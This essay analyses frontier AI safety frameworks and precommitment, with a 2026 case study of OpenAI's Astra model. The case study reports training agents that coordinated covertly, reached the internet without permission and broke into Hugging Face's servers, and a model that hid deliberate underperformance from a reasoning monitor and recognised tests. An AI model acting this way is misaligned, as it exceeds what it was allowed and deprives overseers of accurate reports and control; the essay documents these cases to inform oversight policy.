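| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Layers of defence and security controls, with details in a non-binding plan | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently; strong protection against most thieves | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Equivalent temporary measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights |
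| OpenAI, High | Examples of misuse safeguards; a list of required security practices | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not yet specified in the April 2025 framework | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development as well | The same | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified the safeguards |
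| Google DeepMind | Chosen for each model; recommended security levels | Risk reduced to an "acceptable level" | The "appropriate governance function" | No outside release until that body approves the safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |

Anthropic's default was the most detailed. The temporary measures had to provide the same level of assurance as ASL-3, for example by switching users to a weaker model for certain subjects. Anthropic also promised that if it couldn't meet the security standard a model required, it would not train equally or more capable models. These terms left room for judgement about what counted as equivalent assurance, but they committed the company to costly action if nothing else worked.

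OpenAI's default at the Critical level is as strict on paper, but it lasts only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards and controls, and OpenAI decides what is adequate. When it wrote the framework, OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached that level.

Google DeepMind's default for security is weaker. Even if a model's weights lack the recommended protection, the company can judge their security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind could therefore use low standards across the industry to justify its own.

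The standard of adequacy is the weakest element in all three frameworks. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it strengthened what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

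Under OpenAI's framework, staff choose a way of measuring each safeguard and set a level it must reach. Suggested measures include the resources a red team needs to break the safeguard and how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak. But the framework doesn't specify the levels, so OpenAI can set them after it has seen the model. The chief executive can also accept "any residual risks". An outsider could tell whether OpenAI had written the required report, but not whether the safeguards were good enough.

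A numerical threshold is easier to check, but it isn't necessarily strict. xAI's framework allows deployment if a model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, but an attacker who is refused can usually ask again. The framework also requires a dishonesty rate below one in two on the MASK test, so a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass.

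OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes a more demanding kind of evidence for training. Companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration for now, because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve.

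### Twelve companies' conditions for halting

In METR's December 2025 comparison of 12 companies, six had conditions for halting both deployment and development: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions only for halting deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for halting development, and Cohere had neither.

METR recorded whether each framework contained such a condition, but the wording varies a great deal. Microsoft says that if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until it can. Amazon promises not to deploy a model that exceeds its threshold until it has found adequate safeguards. METR lists NVIDIA as having a condition for pausing development because its framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though it doesn't specify when that would be. The passages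 METR quotes from Google DeepMind give examples of when the risk is acceptable for further development or deployment, but only imply that work would otherwise stop.

Meta separates the two kinds of halt by severity. If a model would significantly help towards a catastrophe but not make one possible, Meta won't release it. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta can't reduce the risk, it stops development. But at this highest level, Meta requires security against theft only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". This wording would let the company use weaker security if strong security proved too expensive.

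### Grading the frameworks

By METR's count, the six companies with both halting conditions also had all seven of the other common elements it looked for, such as capability thresholds and plans for updating the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a stricter assessment from about the same time, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company scored above 34%. The paper gives a score, supporting quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

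The criteria include a stricter form of if-then commitment, in which a company should choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable level of protection, and explain why that protection would keep the risk within a stated limit. If the company can't provide that level of protection, it should pause. This would specify two of the four elements above, the standard of adequacy and the default.

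Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many promised to develop safeguards later without specifying them in advance, and most used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company adopting the group's best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. On governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, such a company would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their peers. On analysing and evaluating risk, even such a company would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist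 yet.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is careless. The study graded written commitments, which may differ from what companies do, and focused more on whether commitments existed than on how good they were. It also relied on subjective judgement, although it published its reasoning so that others can challenge individual scores. Siméon Campos, who worked on the study, was also the lead author of the earlier proposal that the benchmark came from. Other experts might have chosen different criteria or weights. With 65 criteria, a company that had a firm rule for halting could still score poorly because it had no internal audit or risk officer. Anthropic's leading score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so it doesn't describe the current version.

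## One model through the whole loop: OpenAI's Astra in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical for cyberattack, a level none of its earlier models had reached. The company had defined that level in its April 2025 framework but left the safeguards for later. It devised them in August 2026, when it was already testing the model.

In July, other OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was still tightening its security after the break-in when it began to suspect that Astra was Critical, so it would have taken some of that summer's precautions even without a threshold.

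### The July break-in

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble started in May, when AI agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant for installing software. Some also found a way onto the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed. One of the company's teams noticed both in late May. But the leaders who dealt with an outage on that server in early July did not realise what the agents had been doing, and the company's cyber tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs of this kind.

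The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn software flaws into working attacks. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among these. Agents that were stuck looked for answers elsewhere, and by 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and announced its part in the break-in two days later.

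Astra took no part in the break-in. Most of the activity came from a research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. OpenAI had lowered its safeguards for the tests to measure what its models could do. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the research model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

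OpenAI's framework calls for the fullest protection during development only at the Critical level, and the research model had no such rating. The threshold gave no warning, either because OpenAI had failed to notice that the model was Critical or because a model below that level can do serious damage before release.

### From doubt to release in four weeks

On 7 August, after a few days of tests on Astra, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, let the rest continue, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

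On 18 August, OpenAI described a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run. Much of the work on Astra was also waiting to move to more secure systems. By then, OpenAI had introduced the monitoring described in the previous section, which had an overhead of roughly 20%.

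Ten days later, OpenAI restarted the large run. On 1 September, it declared Astra Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. The company would not tell reporters the launch date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Astra came out two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

### The tests behind the verdict

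The Critical level concerns a model attacking well-defended systems with little or no human help. OpenAI combined automated tests with slower trials that its own experts supervised.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated because Astra might have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

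Four other tests allow a direct comparison. Irregular, an outside security company, ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break through software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
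| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks (solved at least once) | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The supervised trials came closest to what the threshold describes. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools. They monitored the work for safety but could not offer ideas or steer it. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

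Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra found serious flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. One way to reach the Critical level is to exploit flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, and a browser and an operating system are only two. OpenAI could have argued that Astra was still at the High level.

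In the text of the system card, OpenAI gives an alarm score for each biology test but none for the cyber tests. Readers can see that Astra was far ahead of its predecessor on the cyber tests, but not how its scores compared with the level OpenAI considered alarming.

OpenAI also rated Astra against its other thresholds. It treated the model as High for biological and chemical weapons because Astra exceeded the alarm score on three of four tests for that level. It judged Astra below High for AI research.

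### Limits on cyber work

OpenAI had to guard against customers using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something on its own. It addressed misuse partly by withholding the strongest cyber functions from most customers. A small group of testers would get them first, followed by vetted defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra normally completed 2.4% of requests to build an exploit demonstrating that a flaw is real, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

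These limits also hinder people who protect computer systems, since they use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. OpenAI acknowledged this drawback, Axios reported. OpenAI also warned customers that its monitoring could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts. Four outside companies tested the defences and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI found some jailbreaks in its own searches that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

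OpenAI relied on training and monitoring to keep Astra from attacking anything on its own. It built a version of ExploitGym in which models could try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But a few days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures does not establish reliability, partly because models may recognise tests. In a simulation of internal coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original work, which several models had done.

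OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers told both models to do badly on a set of questions and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. When testers told Astra to attack the surrounding systems, a monitor that had access to its actions as well as its reasoning caught every successful attack.

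OpenAI can therefore probably spot a blatant break-in, but it concluded that it was unlikely to catch hidden underperformance reliably. This also affects the loop's earlier steps, because a model that hid its abilities could avoid a Critical rating and the safeguards that come with it.

### What OpenAI had decided beforehand

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. ailabwatch pointed out in 2025 that the company had not yet worked out its response to such models.

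OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. From 7 August, it continued only the work that met the stricter controls. It did not decide whether Astra had reached the threshold until 1 September, and by then it considered the safeguards adequate. The framework's wording allows this because OpenAI had tied the halt to a model that reaches the threshold. But OpenAI also chose when to make that decision. If it had treated "cannot rule out" as reaching the threshold, much as Anthropic did for biological weapons in 2025, it would have had to stop developing Astra until it had specified the safeguards.

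It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever specified a Critical standard. On 1 September, it set out what its safeguards had to achieve, such as preventing attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and described the measures it had taken. But it did not publish how well the safeguards on later models would have to perform.

The table shows the main cause of each step and how much of it OpenAI had settled in 2025.

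| Step | Main cause | Settled in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training | Break-in | No |
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above | Break-in | In outline: monitoring was on a list of possible safeguards |
| Delay to the largest training run | Both | Partly: OpenAI had promised to halt development of Critical models |
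| Pause in Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | Threshold | Partly: the promise was a full halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards |
| Monitoring of every use of Astra with tools | Threshold | In outline, as above |
| Strongest cyber functions for selected users only | Threshold | In outline: restricted access was on the same list |
| Adequate safeguards before release | Threshold | Yes, but with no measure of what was adequate |

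OpenAI introduced the two-week pause after the break-in to make its training systems more secure, not in response to Astra's abilities, although the pause covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI's posts on Astra give no exact dates for it. If the pause began on 20 July, when the company traced the break-in to its own agents, it ended around 3 August, before OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical.

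### The paused run and the promised rewrite

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run for future, potentially stronger versions of Astra, four days before it publicly declared the current version Critical. It said that new safety and security requirements were in place by the restart, and it kept some smaller experiments on hold. The second halt, described in the previous section, came about three weeks later. The isolation had failed again, but this time monitors caught the problem.

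The rewrite of the framework has taken longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the work was under way because models were approaching or reaching levels that OpenAI had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 1 September it was still applying the existing version to Astra. It does not appear to have published a new version by early December. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets legal requirements and leaves the older document as the foundation.

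The closest OpenAI has come to rewriting the framework is the description of safeguards it published on 18 November. Training takes place offline and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. Adding these details to the framework would help fill the gap OpenAI left at the Critical level. Until OpenAI does so, they describe its current practice and don't commit it to doing the same with the next Critical model.

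The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. In both accounts, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, senior staff lead the work on separate risks, such as biology and cyberattack. Constantin worries that no single team now looks at the risks as a whole, while OpenAI replies that these leaders all report to its head of safety. The Safety Advisory Group still reviewed Astra's safeguards before the leadership approved the launch.

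### How much the threshold slowed OpenAI

When OpenAI issued its first warning, Constantin (2026) suggested in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that this might be the first time a leading AI company had slowed down because of its own model's abilities. There is a good case for this view. OpenAI acted within a day, on preliminary evidence, and paused work it could have continued. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and most customers still did not get the strongest cyber functions. It also chose the higher rating when the outside tests gave it some grounds for the lower one.

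By 1 September, however, the higher rating placed little extra burden on OpenAI, because the company had already judged its safeguards adequate. Sceptics can also point out that OpenAI designed much of the response after it had the model, and that its own leadership then judged the response sufficient. Outside testers had little time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not complete its tests on longer tasks.

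The quick release does not prove that Astra's safeguards were weak. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber defences since February, when it released the first model it treated as High, and much of Astra's protection extended that work. Outsiders also can't measure the delay, because OpenAI didn't say in its posts when it would otherwise have released Astra.

The threshold did have an effect of its own. OpenAI had already tightened security after the break-in, but doubt about Astra's rating led it to pause further work on the model, monitor all its use with tools and warn the public. The framework had much less influence on which safeguards OpenAI chose or how well they had to work, so the company could choose measures it could finish in a few weeks. The promised halt would be much harder to accept for a model whose safeguards took a year to build, a situation OpenAI did not face with Astra.

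## Why the response is decided before the model exists

OpenAI devised Astra's safeguards after it had the model. Supporters of if-then commitments want companies to choose the response much earlier, for three reasons: a finished model changes the incentives of the people who judge it, safeguards take a long time to build, and a large company struggles to get many teams to prepare for something unless it has clearly told them to.

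These reasons support different kinds of promise. If time is the only problem, a company can draw up a plan and change it whenever it likes, but if it expects its own judgement to get worse, it needs a promise that is hard to change.

### A finished model changes the incentives

Wren did not exist when Northlake wrote its biological rule in January. By June, Northlake has paid for the training, customers are waiting and a rival is about to launch something similar. The executives who approved the rule now have to interpret the inconclusive trial with novices, and they have strong commercial reasons, which they did not have in January, to avoid reading the result as a warning.

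Some of this change comes from money already spent. Suppose Wren cost $500 million to train and will bring in $600 million, and tests in June reveal an expected harm that Northlake values at $200 million. If Northlake had known about the harm in January, it would not have built Wren, because the training cost and the harm add up to $700 million, more than the model will earn. By June, the $500 million has been spent either way, so releasing Wren leaves the company $400 million better off than shelving it.

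That may be a reasonable decision in June, but everyone at Northlake can predict it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build there, and could discourage people by refusing to pay for dams. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is the better policy. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. The officials don't have to be "stupid or evil" for this to happen, because each decision is the best one available at the time.

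Sales contracts could have the same effect at Northlake. If staff expect every finished model to go on sale, managers will promise Wren to customers in March and engineers will leave the filters until later. By June, the company will have contracts but no filters, and launching anyway may look like the least bad option. If staff already believe in January that a rule will be enforced, they will act differently over the next five months, and the company may never face that choice.

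In the flood plain example, the government wants the same things throughout. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people whose preferences change, such as a traveller who knows that the late film will be tempting and so asks for a hotel room without a television (*Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, 1982). The traveller wants now to block a later wish, even though that wish will be sincere. Most changes of preference don't involve this conflict. Someone who isn't hungry after breakfast, for example, still wants to have dinner later.

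Schelling takes an example from a film of *Moby Dick*, in which Captain Ahab has lost a leg and begs his sailors not to let the blacksmith seal the wound with a hot iron. They hold him down, and afterwards he bears them no grudge. Few people would say the sailors should have obeyed him. But Schelling warns against always trusting the self that makes the plans. People who write about getting up in the morning do so when they are awake, so they leave out the view of the self that would rather stay in bed.

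Frameworks are biased toward strict responses. A company writing one can promise a strict response without giving anything up yet, and it doesn't know how useful the model will be. Executives who decide once the model exists know much more. Deciding in advance is therefore better only if pressure distorts the later decision by more than the new knowledge improves it.

The political theorist Jon Elster illustrated precommitment with the story of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster, as Verbeek (2007) reports, defines precommitment as acting now in order to have fewer options later. A company that can rewrite its own framework still has all its options, though the framework makes some of them more embarrassing or expensive. That may or may not be enough to hold the company to its plan.

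In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) revised his earlier view that political constitutions are a way for people to bind themselves. He came to think that people in politics mostly try to bind others, and pointed out that Ulysses, besides having himself tied to the mast, put wax in his rowers' ears. The staff who write a safety framework may likewise be less worried about their own future judgement than about colleagues who will want to launch the model.

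### Safeguards take months to build

Anthropic published outline plans for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024 and activated the safeguards in May 2025. According to Anthropic, its policy had described ASL-3 in significant detail since September 2023. The company therefore had about 20 months' notice, far more than the days or weeks between the end of training and a planned launch.

Committing to a response early lets a company work out when to start preparing. If it expects a model to cross a threshold in two years, it can work backwards to decide when to hire people and what they should build. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

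Building safeguards early can be worthwhile even if the model is unlikely to cross the threshold. Suppose Northlake can build its safeguards for $20 million, and each month that Wren sits idle costs $30 million. If Northlake builds them in advance, it pays $20 million whatever the tests show. If it waits until Wren crosses the threshold and then needs seven months to build them, it pays $230 million ($20 million for the safeguards and $210 million for the delay), but it pays nothing if Wren stays below the threshold. Building early is cheaper on average if the chance of crossing the threshold is above about 9% (20 ÷ 230).

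That calculation assumes that Northlake would keep Wren off the market until the safeguards were ready. If managers expect to launch without them, they have no financial reason to build them early. The time safeguards take is a reason to plan ahead, but the plan may not be carried out unless people also believe that Northlake will keep its promise to wait.

Seven months is also only one company's experience, and it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic could have done the work in an emergency. OpenAI needed only four weeks for Astra, although it could build on earlier work. Some safeguards will take far longer than seven months. Anthropic quotes the research institute RAND as saying that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

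### A fixed requirement gets many teams to prepare

A filter works only if many people do their jobs. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky describes what Anthropic needed to make its models resist jailbreaks. Researchers had to develop good classifiers, and engineers had to keep them running cheaply as the company's products changed. Other staff had to decide which customers to exempt. Anthropic also had to make sure partners who offered its models on their own platforms ran the same classifiers.

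These people had different managers and priorities, and they disagreed about what was dangerous. Suppose a safeguard works only if six teams each do their part, and each team has an 80% chance of doing so without being told. The chance that all six do is 26% (0.8⁶). If a clear requirement raises each team's chance to 97%, the chance that all six do rises to 83%.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very like its policy. The policy gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to meet regularly with people across the company, and it led researchers to prioritize the new classifiers. Karnofsky concedes that those researchers might otherwise have done equally useful work.

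People disagree about how much Anthropic achieved. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that someone could still jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort. That would barely slow down someone serious about building a biological weapon. Habryka had spent only about five hours on the question and acknowledged that the estimate could be wrong. If it is right, the policy coordinated a lot of work that did little to improve safety.

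Such a requirement is easier to agree on before anyone has to pay for it. As the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, people who doubt that a dangerous ability will ever appear can accept the requirement because they expect to pay for little more than some tests. If the ability does appear, they will have to pay more than they expected.

This kind of coordination may not require a strict penalty. Karnofsky thinks the policy influenced people mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew the company had publicly declared a goal that its leaders supported. Anyone whose work endangered the goal met resistance. He thinks the prospect of public embarrassment, annoyed bosses and bad performance reviews is still a strong incentive, though a weaker one than the prospect of having to stop training models.

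### The case against deciding early

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, is now one of the main critics of rigid commitments. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he discloses that he is married to the company's president. He has a stake in the outcome, but he also spent a year working under the old rules.

The most basic objection is that companies can't foresee what they will need. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its models were essentially chat interfaces. By 2026, they could browse the web, run code and use computers. Rules written for a chatbot are likely to focus on what users might get it to say, and may barely cover an agent that breaks into another company's servers. The economists Halac and Yared observe a similar problem with government budget rules, which can't prescribe a policy for every possible shock,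 so it may be best to leave some discretion.

A poor rule can do harm, because staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Even agreeing on the purpose can be hard. According to Karnofsky, some people at Anthropic thought the ASL-3 security standard required the company to stop skilled employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, which was unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't, and on their reading the company would probably have met the standard without some of its most demanding new measures.

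One of those measures was a limit on how much data can leave the network. Weights are very large files, so a limit can greatly slow a theft. A two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed. Karnofsky considers the limits a good bet overall, but worries that the focus on protecting weights took attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company more secure against all sorts of attacks.

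The problem was worse at the higher levels, where Anthropic's policy seemed to call for protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky writes that staff could either try long shots ("Hail Marys") that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't apply soon. The urgency that had helped with ASL-3 was gone. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable, and when reaching it would be useful even if the company has misjudged the danger.

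Some of these failures were easier to foresee than others. Habryka says he told Anthropic employees for years that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and that they dismissed the warning. If so, the company could have avoided at least one bad commitment by listening to critics, without abandoning commitments altogether.

A deeper disagreement is about what a commitment is for. Anthropic had based its requirements on what would make a model safe, whereas Karnofsky wants goals a company can reach. An achievable goal gives staff something useful to work towards. But if the necessary safeguards are out of reach, meeting a lesser goal leaves the model dangerous, whereas a rule based on safety would require the company to stop. Karnofsky accepts that voluntary policies can't keep the risk low on their own, and thinks one company stopping would achieve little while its rivals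 carried on. Readers who think a single reckless release could be catastrophic will find it harder to give up the stricter rule.

### How much freedom to leave

Economists have asked how much freedom people should leave to a later self who is tempted but also better informed. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a saver who expects to learn something about their immediate need for money, but also to want to spend too much. The saver can limit their choices beforehand, and nobody else can observe how great the need is.

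In a simple case, a saver's need is 1 in an ordinary year and 1.5 in an emergency. When the time comes, the saver gives the future only a fraction β of the weight they would have given it in advance. If β is 0.8, an ordinary year feels like a need of 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8), which is still less than a real emergency, so it is worth leaving some choice. If β is 0.6, an ordinary year feels like a need of 1.67, which is more than a real emergency, so the saver does best to fix one amount in advance.

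When needs vary continuously, the best arrangement always includes a minimum amount of saving. A saver who wants to spend more than a certain amount would be overspending however great the need, so there is no reason to allow it. If the temptation is mild, the minimum is the only restriction required for almost any distribution of needs. As the temptation gets stronger, the minimum should rise.

Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a government that is biased towards spending, where the answer is a cap on its budget. For an AI company, the reasoning suggests a minimum level of safeguards that executives can exceed but can't go below. The comparison is limited because saving is a single quantity, while a company can meet the minimum for one safeguard and neglect a more useful one. The savings model also depends on the saver being unable to break the rule.

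It also shows that if an outsider could verify the saver's circumstances, the saver could write the exceptions into a contract and avoid the temptation altogether. The case for a rigid rule is therefore strongest when only the company can see the evidence.

### When a rule beats a later judgement

A simple example shows how accurate a rule has to be. Let *v* be the benefits of releasing a finished model minus the harms, and suppose *v* is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The right choice is to release the model if *v* is positive.

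Suppose first that Northlake's executives decide in June. They know *v* exactly, but they add a bias *b*, between 0 and 1, in favour of release. They release every model with *v* above −*b*, so they wrongly release the harmful models with *v* between −*b* and 0. A fraction *b*/2 of all models falls in that range, and the average harm of those models is also *b*/2, so the average loss from letting the executives decide is *b*²/4.

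Now suppose that Northlake follows a rule it fixed in January, which depends on a test. The test correctly shows whether *v* is positive or negative with probability *p*, regardless of how large *v* is. When the test is wrong, Northlake releases a harmful model or holds back a useful one, and the average loss is 1/2. The average loss from the rule is (1 − *p*)/2, so the rule is better when:

*b*² > 2(1 − *p*)

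If the bias is 0.4, the executives lose 0.04 on average. A rule loses 0.025 if its test is right 95% of the time and 0.05 if its test is right 90% of the time, so it does better than the executives only when the test is right more than 92% of the time.

The rule can do worse than the executives even when it makes fewer mistakes. Executives with a bias of 0.4 make the wrong choice for 20% of models, twice as often as a rule that is right 90% of the time. But they are wrong only about models that are slightly or moderately harmful, whereas the rule sometimes releases a terrible model or blocks an excellent one.

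Poor foresight lowers *p*. Suppose the test is right 97% of the time if the January rule still addresses the right danger, but only 50% of the time if it doesn't. If there is a 20% chance that the rule is out of date, the test's overall accuracy is about 88% (0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 50%), which is too low to beat executives with a bias of 0.4.

Northlake could also use the rule as a minimum, as in the savings model. Executives could hold back a model that passed the test but could not release one that failed. If the test wrongly fails a useful model, the executives can't correct the mistake, and the average loss from such mistakes is (1 − *p*)/4. If the test wrongly passes a harmful model, the executives still hold it back unless *v* is between −*b* and 0, so the average loss is only (1 − *p*)*b*²/4. With a bias of 0.4 and a test that is right 90% of the time, the total average loss is 0.029, which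 is lower than with either the executives alone or the rule alone.

| Bias towards release | Executives' average loss | Accuracy above which a fixed rule is better | Accuracy above which a minimum is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 92% | 86% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 82% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 68% | 61% |

Nobody has measured the bias of real executives or the accuracy of a real rule, and current tests give little reason to assume 95% accuracy. The model favors the executives, who in practice rely on much of the same ambiguous evidence as the rule. It also treats the worst possible harm as no larger than the greatest possible benefit. If the harm could be far larger, Northlake should be more willing to hold back useful models, whether a rule or an executive decides.

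### Evidence from heart trials

Drug trials offer a rough test of whether deciding in advance changes the outcome. Researchers usually measure many things in a trial, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If they choose the main measure after seeing the results, they can pick one on which the drug did well. Since about 2000, they have increasingly had to declare their main measure in a public registry beforehand.

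Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the American government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main measure. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did.

Twelve of the 25 later trials did find a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If the researchers had been free to choose their main measure afterwards, almost half might have reported a success, and the results would have looked much more like those of the earlier trials.

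An AI company has the same freedom if it decides after testing which result counts. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one test. If Northlake runs five independent tests and can rely on whichever it likes, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that the model will look safe on at least one.

Kaplan and Irvin checked some other explanations for the change. The later trials were about as likely as the earlier ones to compare the drug with a placebo. The drug industry was also still involved, helping with 23 of the 25 later trials. But the study can't show that registration caused the change. All of the later trials had registered in advance and none of the earlier ones had, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. For example, ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to add any benefit, and the institute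 had become more involved in designing the trials.

However, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* compared registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs and found that the registered ones were just as likely to favour the drug. One possible reason is that researchers registered early when they expected a good result.

Even if registration did cause the change in the heart trials, it only required researchers to report a particular measure, not to withdraw a profitable drug. The trials therefore support choosing tests and alarm scores before seeing the results, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a company would carry out an expensive response because it had promised to.

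### What to fix early and what can wait

Deciding early helps a company most when pressure would distort a later decision or when the work takes a long time. Pressure is most likely to affect how sure the company has to be before it acts, who decides, and what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. Northlake can settle all of these without knowing much about Wren. It can also start early on work that would help against many dangers. The Carnegie Endowment primer gave strong security for model weights as an example, although Karnofsky is now less sure that securing them should be the priority.

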